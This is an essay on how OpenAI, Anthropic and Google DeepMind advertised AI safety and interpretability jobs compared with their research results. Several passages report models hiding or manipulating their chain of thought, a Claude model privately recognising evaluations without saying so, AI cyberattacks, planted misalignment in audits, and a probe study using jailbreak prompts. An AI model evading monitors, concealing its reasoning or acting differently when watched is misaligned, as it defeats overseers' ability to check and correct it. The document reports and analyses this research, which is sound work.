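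Leike is a good witness on this point because he ran the team and already led the alignment group that part of it came from, so he would have known who was thinking of leaving. His account calls for some caution, since he had left OpenAI on bad terms and joined Anthropic, a competitor. But the remark is not especially flattering to him either, because he helped write the announcement that kept those people in place.

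However, he was describing an effect, and the pledge could have helped OpenAI keep its staff even if nobody made it for that purpose. The 2016 email is stronger evidence of motive because Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for openness while the policy was in force. No comparable statement about the compute pledge seems to have become public.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that Altman had staff in mind. Thezvi says he used promises of large investments in safety to recruit, and the New Yorker article gives an example from late 2022 of him talking about things he then did not do. Thezvi is a harsh critic of Altman, and discusses the team under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake". The pledge's vagueness would also have suited someone who did not intend to be held to it, although people also write vague promises when they are in a hurry.

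Other evidence weakens the case that OpenAI created the team to retain staff. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman had been talking about endowing a prize before he switched, in the spring of 2023, to the idea of a team inside OpenAI. A prize would presumably have been open to outsiders and done little to keep employees from leaving, so he was apparently considering large sums for alignment before he chose an option that helped with retention. He could have switched to retain staff, but he could equally have expected researchers with access to OpenAI's models to make more progress.

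Leike and Sutskever wrote the agenda, and their later actions suggest that they believed in it. Sutskever made it his main research focus, and Leike fought for the compute and resigned after he failed to get it. But neither could allocate chips on his own authority, and the executives with that authority turned the team down. The announcement could therefore be sincere about the science even though its claims about resources turned out to be wrong. An applicant who judged it by the quality of its ideas, or by Leike and Sutskever's reputations, would have missed this problem.

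### Later safety teams and a well-paid vacancy

In September 2024 Altman put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new Mission Alignment team. Despite its name, the team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, not to work on the technical problem that Leike's team had worked on. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in 2026 that the company had broken up the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

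OpenAI's December 2025 advertisement for a head of preparedness shows how its appeal to safety staff had changed. Aleksander Madry, who previously held the post, had moved to a role in AI reasoning in 2024, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*. Altman promoted the vacancy on X, asking for someone to help defenders use AI for cybersecurity without also helping attackers, to deal with biological dangers in a similar way, and to gain confidence in the safety of systems that can improve themselves.

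Leike and Sutskever had offered recruits a major scientific problem and the compute to work on it. Altman offered a high salary for work on risks that were arriving with each new model, and warned that it would be "a stressful job". His post is harder to accuse of overselling, because he did not predict success and a salary is much easier to check than a share of compute.

The organisation around a well-paid job can still change. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July.

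An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate areas of risk. They disagree about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. The organisation chart doesn't show who can demand compute and delay a release, which a researcher considering a job there would want to know.

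### The agenda in late 2026

OpenAI has kept the central idea of the 2023 plan, even though the team no longer exists. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the company's first priority as "building an automated AI researcher, iterating with it on the alignment problem". Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI says it has already met an earlier goal, a system that can do the work of a research intern on well-defined tasks, and hopes to have the full automated researcher by March 2028.

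But Pachocki's researcher would do AI research in general, including making models more capable, while the one Leike and Sutskever described was supposed to do alignment research. Pachocki says OpenAI is concentrating on this broader goal because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also thinks progress on alignment has usually been tied to progress in AI generally. If he is right, the broader goal makes scientific sense. It is also the version that a company under competitive pressure would be most willing to fund.

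Pachocki divides alignment into goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do what it is asked, and value alignment, which is whether it holds to general principles, such as honesty, when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. He regards generalisation as the fundamental difficulty, as the Superalignment team did in its December 2023 paper, and he acknowledges weaknesses in current methods. Labs can reward a model for following written principles, usually with another AI as the judge, but the model may not apply them in situations its training did not cover. They can also train it on material that encourages good behaviour, but later training on very hard goals may teach it to reason its way around what it learned.

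Since OpenAI can't be sure that its training has worked, it relies heavily on monitoring. Its main method has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Pachocki says that this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing any. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and "adversarial auditing", which it presents as a form of stress-testing. These have much the same purpose as the validation and stress tests of 2023.

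Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training smarter models is that the world needs them as a defence against the dangers of AI. Kahn finds this circular, which is not quite right because Pachocki is thinking mostly of defence against other people's AI. But the argument still requires OpenAI's own systems to be trustworthy, and Pachocki says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wrote that ten months before the deadline Leike and Sutskever had set for solving the core technical problems.

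His essay would work poorly as a job advertisement. He does not invite anyone to apply, and he says he hopes companies will voluntarily slow down. He writes that OpenAI invests "heavily" in alignment methods but does not say what share of its compute they receive, so this time outsiders have no figure to hold the company to.

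## Anthropic's case for mechanistic interpretability

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, which left little time to check its claims against results. Anthropic has worked on mechanistic interpretability since its founding in 2021. It has published research papers, job advertisements that cite them, and an essay by its chief executive that later appeared on a reading list for applicants. Readers can compare what the company told scientists with what it told potential hires, and check both against later results. Much of this comparison concerns a technical problem that researchers call superposition.

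### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neural network contains many units called neurons, each of which produces a number in response to the text the network is processing. Many neurons respond to a mixture of concepts, which makes the network much harder to understand than if each neuron stood for one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a researcher who sees it activate learns very little about what the network is doing.

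Superposition is a proposed explanation for why one neuron can respond to unrelated things. On this account, a network represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Suppose a network has only two neurons. Korean text activates the first, DNA sequences activate the second, and web requests activate both equally. Someone studying only the first neuron would find that it responds to both Korean text and web requests. If both neurons are at 1, the text could be a web request, or it could contain Korean and DNA together. Korean and DNA appear together so rarely that the network can treat the pattern as a web request and hardly ever be wrong, which is how three features can fit into two neurons.

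A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the hidden features. It is a separate neural network, which researchers train on recordings of the first network's neurons. It approximates each recording, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, its fixed combination of neurons scaled to length 1. Each f is the strength of that feature in the recording and can't be negative, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty favours representations that use few features. In the example, the autoencoder could represent two neurons at 1 as Korean text and DNA, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could also represent them as a web request alone at strength 1.41, since that feature's direction has about 0.71 on each neuron. Training favours the second representation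 because its penalty is lower.

Bricken and colleagues had also tried building networks without superposition, and found that neurons could still mix concepts. Their toy example has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, each predicting a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average error of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. Partly because of this result, the team stopped trying to design readable networks and instead extracted features from ordinary ones after training.

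### Results from a very small model

For their main experiment, Bricken and colleagues used about the simplest language model that has the problem, with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion recordings of those neurons' activity and focused on a set of 4,096 features. One feature responds mainly to Arabic script, and no single neuron does anything similar. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text, but 81 per cent of the text on which the feature is active and 98 per cent of the text on which it is strongly active.

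The team chose that feature because it was easy to analyse, so they also tested a random set. One of the paper's authors scored features and neurons on how well he could explain them, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12, meaning he had a confident and consistent explanation.

It is harder to say how much of the model these features explain. The team replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's approximation and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The loss in performance was 21 per cent of what switching the neurons off would have caused, so by this measure the features captured 79 per cent of the neurons' contribution. Bricken and colleagues warned readers to take the figure with "a significant grain of salt", partly because they expected a long tail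 of rare features, so each further gain would require more features than the last.

Neel Nanda, then an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on a different one-layer model and reported that the core results seemed to hold. But more than half of the features he found almost never fired, and nearly all of these were versions of a single feature that he couldn't interpret. Anthropic published his comments with the paper.

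### "Primarily an engineering challenge"

Anthropic soon used the paper to recruit. In its advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, online in April 2024, the company called superposition "the main blocker" to understanding language models and said the paper had convinced it that the problem had gone "from an open research question to primarily an engineering challenge". It was therefore interested in hiring engineers "now more than ever". The job paid $280,000 to $520,000 a year plus equity, and applicants needed significant software experience but could still be learning about interpretability.

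The advertisement resembles OpenAI's description of alignment as a machine learning problem. Both labs told skilled people from a neighbouring field that the remaining work was the kind they already knew how to do.

Anthropic had made the claim before the advertisement, when it announced the paper in October 2023. In the announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, it wrote that for the first time the next main obstacle seemed to be "engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues had been more cautious in the paper, writing that it "increasingly seems" that "a large chunk" of the agenda would depend on engineering and scaling, which they noted frontier labs were good at. The claim thus became firmer from the paper to the announcement, and again in the advertisement. Some of that is normal when people shorten a text, but applicants would have wanted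 to know about the qualifications that were dropped.

The paper also listed several open scientific problems. The research team did not know how the number of features or the amount of data would have to grow with model size, and the paper said the answers would determine whether the approach could work on frontier models at all. It described the team as "wandering in the dark" to some extent, because they had no systematic way to tell whether the features they extracted were good. Even if sparse autoencoders solved superposition completely, someone would still have to turn millions of small observations into an understanding of the whole model, which the paper called another fundamental barrier.

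The engineering problem was large. Bricken and colleagues considered a single layer of 10,000 neurons and an autoencoder with 100 times as many features. The autoencoder would need about 20 billion parameters, because each of its million features has 10,000 connections going in and 10,000 coming out. They thought training it could take more compute than training the model under study. An engineer who joined to work on this would have found the job as described, but could have been misled about how much of the science was finished.

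Anthropic's other advertisements from the same period gave a different impression. In *Team Manager, Interpretability*, which also cites the 2023 paper, the company said it was still "exploring novel approaches" to obstacles such as superposition. It told prospective managers that "few things can accelerate this work more than great managers", having used almost the same sentence about "great infrastructure" to attract engineers. In *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, it more modestly told scientists that the team was inventing the field as it worked and that "the first textbook is years away". Anthropic first posted that text in July, apparently in 2023 and so before the paper came out, which may be why it omits the claim that superposition had become mainly an engineering challenge. But the company was still using the text the following April.

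### What happened to the claim

The engineers did what Anthropic hired them to do. In May 2024, eight months after the first paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported extracting features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling to customers. In 2023, many people would have doubted that a method tested on 512 neurons would work on a commercial model so soon. Anthropic may already have had some of these results when the April advertisement was online. If so, it had better grounds for confidence than applicants could see.

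The scientific problems have lasted longer. In the abstract of the May 2026 edition, Templeton et al. (2026) write that their set of features is incomplete and that they "lack rigorous methods" for checking whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes. Bricken and colleagues described much the same gap in 2023. Anthropic was right to advertise superposition as mainly an engineering problem if solving it means getting large numbers of readable features out of a commercial model, but the claim was premature if solving it means knowing that those features are the ones the model uses.

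Recent work from Anthropic also raises doubts about how serious the original obstacle was. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed. They selected neurons in openly available models based on what made each neuron fire and what it contributed to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches, and they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The work is only two weeks old and does not refute superposition, but it suggests that some of what people wanted from sparse autoencoders may be available without them.

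Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, its priorities have "shifted substantially" towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of detail. His reasons are mostly practical. Like Pachocki at OpenAI, he worries that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude and other AI systems have also misbehaved in notable ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and researchers need to find out why.

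Lindsey does not call the original programme a failure, and a team could make this change only because dangerous behaviour had become more urgent. But the team would have found it harder to set aside a programme that was close to fully explaining how models work.

### Later advertisements and their pay

By June 2025, Anthropic had removed the claim about engineering from its research engineer advertisement. It now told applicants that the team had "focused on resolving" superposition and that its millions of features represented progress, which was a fair summary. Anthropic was still using this text in January 2026.

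Anthropic had rewritten the advertisement by March 2026. A copy on another job site has a reading list that includes Amodei's essay on interpretability, a post about engineering challenges, a *60 Minutes* segment and an article from The New Yorker. In the new text, which was on its own job board in April, Anthropic said the science was "now applied directly in safety audits on frontier models, with real deadlines". It called engineering "a bottleneck" and told applicants they needed no research experience. These claims are better than the one from 2024, because engineering can be a bottleneck whether or not the science is finished, and outsiders can look for the results of an audit.

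In August 2026 Anthropic advertised a new post, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, for someone to help turn research code into dependable tools for audits. For years Anthropic had told applicants that a mechanistic understanding was "the most robust way to make advanced systems safe". It left that sentence out of this advertisement and said that the team applied its "best techniques" to keep AI safe.

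Anthropic was slower to update its advertisement for research scientists. A July 2026 copy of *Research Scientist, Interpretability* (2026) still describes resolving superposition as the short-term focus and a full mechanistic understanding as the overall goal, although by Lindsey's account the team had been moving away from that programme for months. Neglect is a more likely explanation than a decision to keep recruiting for an agenda the team had lost interest in, because the text calls a study of Claude Haiku 3.5 the team's "most recent work", as the engineer's advertisement had done in June 2025, and contains the same stray quotation mark. Either way, a scientist who applied that summer to work on full decomposition would have had an outdated idea of the job.

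The table shows the annual salaries that Anthropic advertised, before equity. Some of the 2026 figures come from copies on other job sites.

| Role in interpretability | April 2024 | January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | $280,000–$520,000 | $315,000–$560,000 | $315,000–$560,000 (April) |
| Research scientist | $280,000–$600,000 | $315,000–$560,000 | $350,000–$850,000 (July) |
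| Manager | $320,000–$485,000 | $340,000–$425,000 | – |
| Infrastructure engineer | – | – | $320,000–$485,000 (August) |

The manager's figure for January 2026 comes from Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, in which the company said it had no such vacancy and suggested that readers apply to be engineers or scientists. The biggest change was in the top salary for a scientist, which had risen from $560,000 to $850,000 by March 2026. The range for research engineers stayed the same, even though Anthropic was telling them that engineering was the bottleneck. Salaries also depend on what rival employers offer, so this is weak evidence of which kind of work the team needed most. Still, Anthropic was prepared to pay far more for scientists two years after describing its main obstacle as mostly engineering.

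### Amodei's essay

The reading list includes Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which compares the goal of interpretability research to a highly accurate MRI scanner for AI. Researchers would scan a model for a tendency to lie or seek power, treat the problem with further training, and scan again. Amodei warns against training a model directly on the scan's results, because it could learn to pass the scan while keeping the problem.

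Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The goal is more urgent for Amodei because he thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If he was right, a diagnostic method that was ready in 2032 would come too late for the first such systems.

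Amodei acknowledged that most of the work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the team had found perhaps 3 per cent. Researchers had also traced circuits, which are groups of features that affect one another. One circuit showed how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected there to be millions.

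He then asks several groups for help. He writes that it is "an ideal time to join the field", tells neuroscientists that artificial networks are much easier to collect data from than brains, and mentions that Anthropic has vacancies for research scientists and engineers. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and writes that academics can study many parts of it without huge amounts of compute.

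That last point is in tension with the 2023 paper, which predicted that much of the agenda would depend on the kind of large-scale engineering at which frontier labs excel. Both statements can be true, since some questions need a frontier model and others don't. But engineers heard that the field needed large-scale engineering, which academics were told they could manage without.

Amodei's appeal to competitors is harder to explain as recruitment. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind expand their interpretability teams, they will bid for the same few specialists and make Anthropic less distinctive, so a company that cared only about hiring would not have made the appeal. His encouragement of academics is more ambiguous, because they train students who might later work for Anthropic or go elsewhere.

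Amodei also gives competitors a commercial reason to invest in interpretability. He writes that Anthropic will try to use it to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a decision. One of his examples is mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their assessments. He says competitors who dislike this prospect should invest too. This may be a tactic to get them to spend more on safety, but it means that from 2025 Anthropic had a commercial reason to promote interpretability in addition to its need to hire researchers.

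### An agenda older than the company

The best evidence against a hiring explanation is that Anthropic's founders were interested in interpretability before they started the company. Chris Olah, one of the seven co-founders, worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI. When he and Amodei left OpenAI, the founders made this existing interest a central part of the new company's research. Choosing interpretability may also have helped persuade Olah and his colleagues to join, though Amodei does not say that Olah made it a condition.

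Amodei also cites interpretability as evidence that Anthropic takes its mission seriously. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, in early 2025, the host, Mike Froman, told him that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission "all marketing" and asked for examples to the contrary. Amodei's first example was interpretability. He said that it had no commercial value for the first four years, but that Anthropic kept a team on it despite fierce competition and published all the team's work so that others could benefit.

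The argument is good but incomplete. A company interested only in selling products would probably have put those people on something else. However, research can be worth money to an employer without appearing in a product, and Amodei had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast a few months earlier that interpretability often helped attract people who joined Anthropic. Publishing the work also helps with recruiting, because researchers are more likely to be drawn to a team whose papers they have read.

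Whether recruitment alone could justify such a team depends on the company's size. Suppose the team has 20 members who cost $400,000 each, or $8 million a year before compute. It would pay for itself if its presence made 100 other employees willing to work for $80,000 less than they would otherwise demand. If the company had only 20 other employees, each would have to give up $400,000, which is hardly plausible. These figures are invented, and a team can also attract people whom no salary would have brought in. Still, recruitment is a weak explanation for why a very small company took up interpretability, though it explains much better why a large company keeps talking about it.

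### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection

A month after Amodei's essay, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field deserved far less attention than it was getting. They compared AI models to the weather. Meteorologists don't predict storms by following every molecule, and they said researchers should likewise study large patterns of activity in a model instead of its smallest parts.

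Their second argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The numbers that make up such a model take up terabytes, while the explanation might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. The omissions will often be the unusual cases in which AI systems are most dangerous.

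They then review the field's record. One early method, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but researchers found in 2020 that the highlights barely changed when they replaced parts of the model with random numbers. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in a model with 70 billion parameters, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind had also just lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after disappointing results.

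Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability survives partly because of who works in it, and suggest that the ideal of a complete explanation attracts mathematically minded people. They also say the attention the work receives should depend on its results and not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". This is close to saying that self-selection and advocacy have kept the field going. It remains a plausible guess, because they offer no evidence about why researchers chose the field or how grantmakers made their decisions. Hendrycks also has a stake in the dispute, because he helped develop representation engineering, the alternative the article recommends.

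Some of the criticism applies less well to Anthropic's work. Bricken and colleagues ran a version of the test that saliency maps had failed. They scrambled their model's weights, trained an autoencoder on the result, and got features for single words and others that they couldn't interpret. The richer features from the real model therefore did reflect something it had learned. The argument about size is also less damaging if researchers only want to answer particular questions, such as whether a model represents its situation as a test, because they don't need a complete account of the model to do so.

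### What the audits found

Anthropic had some practical evidence for interpretability when Amodei wrote his essay. One of its teams had given a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published the best reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott a year later, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their method uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a recording of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the recording from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so a description that omits something important tends to score badly.

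Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The method helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour and revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. An auditor who read only Claude's written answers would have missed those cases, and might have assumed that Claude would behave just as well when it did not believe it was being evaluated. The team checked its findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with access to the method did better than those without it.

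These results contradict the claim in AI Frontiers that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", but they do less to support the agenda that Anthropic advertised in 2024. The new method describes a model's overall state in words instead of breaking the model into components and tracing how they interact. This is closer to the study of large patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions. The evidence also comes from Anthropic's researchers, who mostly studied Anthropic's models and had some freedom to choose which cases to present.

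Amodei wanted a scan by 2027 that would find most of a model's problems before they led to misbehaviour. That is a harder test than case studies or a planted flaw, which can show that a tool finds some problems but not what share of a real model's problems it would miss. Much of the work Lindsey describes instead involves investigating misbehaviour after it has happened. That work is useful, and engineers who joined for the audits are doing roughly the job advertised.

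## Google DeepMind's hiring posts and its change of course on interpretability

Anthropic was still advertising for scientists to resolve superposition in the summer of 2026. But Google DeepMind's safety team, disappointed with sparse autoencoders, the main tool for that job, had cut back its work on them in early 2025 and soon told applicants so. The team wrote long hiring posts in May 2022, February 2025 and July 2026, so readers can compare what it told recruits with what it did next.

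### What the team offered in 2022, 2025 and 2026

In May 2022 DeepMind was hiring for both of its alignment teams. The Scalable Alignment Team had a few large projects built around getting AI systems to criticise their own answers. One proposal was debate, in which two AI agents argue over an answer and a person judges, so that each agent can point out errors the person would have missed. The Alignment Team had many small projects. One was to explain grokking, in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training data suddenly learns the general rule. Another was to develop interpretability tools "along similar lines as Anthropic's work". This fits Amodei's claim that rivals took up interpretability after losing recruits to Anthropic, but DeepMind's researchers may simply have admired the work.

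The two teams wanted a wide range of people, including cognitive scientists with no machine learning experience, and did not name any particular shortage. The Alignment Team's main attraction was freedom. Researchers could start a project if they persuaded a manager that it would reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity and persuaded enough colleagues to help. The team described itself as "a collection of people with very different research agendas and perspectives".

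By February 2025 the two teams had become the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, and Rohin Shah, one of its leaders, said that people were "by far our biggest resource bottleneck" and that no project was waiting for compute. He estimated that increasing staff by a given percentage, up to 25 per cent, would do about ten times as much good as increasing compute by the same percentage. On that estimate, a team of 50 would gain roughly as much from one more researcher as from 20 per cent more compute.

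Candidates who remembered OpenAI's Superalignment team would have been glad to hear this but had no way to check it. But Shah also acknowledged that Google's bureaucracy could add significant delays and that experiments took longer to repeat than they had during his doctorate.

He also listed six things he hoped the team would achieve by the end of 2025, and guessed that it would manage four or five. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes work that matches at least three of them: a published plan for AGI safety, tests of whether models can act stealthily, and studies of when a model's written reasoning is informative. A fourth goal was to build safeguards that read a model's internal activity and outperform those that only watch its behaviour. Google now uses safeguards that read internal activity, but Shah and Farquhar do not compare the two kinds. The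 team has published little on the other two goals, which were about debate and protection against misuse. Shah's forecast may have been slightly high.

The newest agendas in the 2026 post are deep alignment and stress testing. Deep alignment means working with the teams that train Gemini, Google's main AI model, on methods that should carry over to later systems. Farquhar and Shah also plan to prepare for models whose chain of thought people can no longer follow. They believe more staff would speed up the work, but they no longer call a lack of people the bottleneck. They ask readers not to email them because they get too many messages to answer. They value engineers' skills mostly in combination with AI coding tools, and they expect most candidates who refuse to use these tools in interviews to fail.

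| | May 2022 | February 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agendas | Debate and self-criticism; a varied portfolio that included interpretability | Amplified oversight, mechanistic interpretability, monitoring, protection against severe misuse | Deep alignment, control, amplified oversight, models with unreadable reasoning |
| What was scarce | Nothing named | People, much more than compute | Nothing named, though more people would help |
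| What recruits would get | Wide freedom to choose projects | Frontier models, ample compute, influence on Google's policies | Similar access and influence, a shared approach, research that few others do |

### Why the 2026 post puts some people off

An advertisement that mentions frontier models appeals to nearly everyone who might apply. Farquhar and Shah's description of how their team differs from those at Anthropic and OpenAI should discourage some good candidates, so it would not suit a recruiter who only wanted to attract people. Suppose that 100 qualified people share the team's outlook and another 100 do not. If a general advertisement persuades half of each group to apply, the team gets 100 applications, half of them from people who share its outlook. If a frank description of the outlook persuades 60 of the first group and 20 of the second, the team gets only 80 applications, but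 three quarters of them come from people who will probably like the work.

A sensible researcher could prefer the opposite of each point in the description, so it helps separate people who would suit the team from those who wouldn't. For example, the team prefers "knowledge over advocacy." Labs can train a model on its own chain of thought, but this may teach the model to hide its reasoning. Farquhar and Shah say that their team studied when such training is risky instead of building demonstrations of it going badly. Such a study is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to train a model this way, while a striking demonstration might do more to alarm a government. Someone who thinks that alarming governments is the urgent task would be unhappy on this team. Farquhar and Shah concede that advocacy is obviously important in some circumstances and that it would be bad if everyone concentrated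 purely on knowledge.

The two are hard to separate in practice. One reader pointed out that Google DeepMind had contributed to a position paper, with no new experiments, on the value of being able to monitor a model's chain of thought. A team member agreed that the distinction was not clear-cut, and said it mattered more for decisions inside the company, such as how much time to spend building influence. The first achievement in Shah and Farquhar's summary is also a change in other people's opinions. They think their work helped move the field from dismissing chains of thought as unfaithful to wanting to preserve them. They did this largely with evidence, which fits the stated preference, but a recruit who hoped to avoid persuasion entirely might be surprised.

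The application process also filters candidates. Farquhar and Shah ask applicants for a bluntly worded paragraph on why they want to join, because a CV rarely shows whether someone believes that AGI may come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. They also point readers to an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in which Shah said catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. He thought getting safety work implemented inside a frontier company was harder than deciding what the work should be. Readers who find these views complacent can learn of them before applying.

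This sorting also makes agreement within the team weaker evidence that its plans are right. In 2022 the Alignment Team encouraged its members to seek out colleagues with very different perspectives, while in 2026 Farquhar and Shah want everyone's work to feed into one overall approach. If eight out of ten members had backed a plan in 2022, their support would have been stronger evidence for the plan than the same vote in 2026, when the team was recruiting people likely to agree. The change may still be sensible, because a team putting safeguards into a product has to agree on what to build, unlike a team exploring ideas.

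### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

Neel Nanda, who reproduced Anthropic's 2023 results as an outsider, leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability group, which is part of the same safety team. The group spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda and Shah, reported on whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods could not.

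They chose the task of recognising when someone is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful, even if the request is disguised. The simple method was a linear probe. As a model reads a prompt, it produces thousands of internal numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on. The probe gives each a weight and adds them up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

Researchers set the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on labelled examples, and a score above zero means "harmful". The alternative was to apply the same kind of formula to only a few of a sparse autoencoder's features, sometimes just one.

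Smith and colleagues expected the probe with fewer features to work better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe with thousands of weights can easily learn accidental patterns in the training data. If the harmful examples ended in brackets more often than the harmless ones, an ordinary probe might learn to detect brackets and miss harmful prompts without them. A probe that could use only a feature meaning "harmful request" would not have this problem.

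To find out, they trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into helping. Four kinds of jailbreak appeared in the training prompts, and two others appeared only in the test. The researchers also made harmless prompts that looked harmful. A training prompt might ask how many words a dangerous request contained, while a test prompt might ask for synonyms of the request's key words.

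The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together worked well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where Smith and colleagues had hoped the features would have an advantage. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

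Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation of the model's activity. This probe did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the activity itself, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information about harmful intent.

The autoencoders did help in one way, because their readable features quickly revealed accidental clues in the data, such as the brackets. The researchers removed these clues before making the comparison, which slightly favoured the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned them.

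Smith and colleagues said that their result on one task would not have been enough by itself to give up on the method. A model might represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case an autoencoder could work properly and still perform worse. But other researchers had reported similar disappointments when they used sparse autoencoders to detect concepts, remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match the autoencoders even at spotting bad data. They had wanted the autoencoders to perform better, but their promising results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a strong alternative. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

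Later work has supported their doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore approximate a model's activity fairly well without finding the features that produced it. Nanda's group had spent much of 2024 trying to improve this approximation.

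Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritize fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. They kept the method for exploring puzzling behaviour and still thought it worth studying why it fell short.

### What applicants knew, and when

The general hiring post of February 2025 gave no hint of this, and would not have discouraged someone who wanted to study sparse autoencoders from applying. The team named mechanistic interpretability as one of its two examples of alignment work, and referred applicants to an overview of its research from August 2024, when the team's interpretability work focused on sparse autoencoders. Shah wrote that the biggest change since then was a plan to do much more monitoring.

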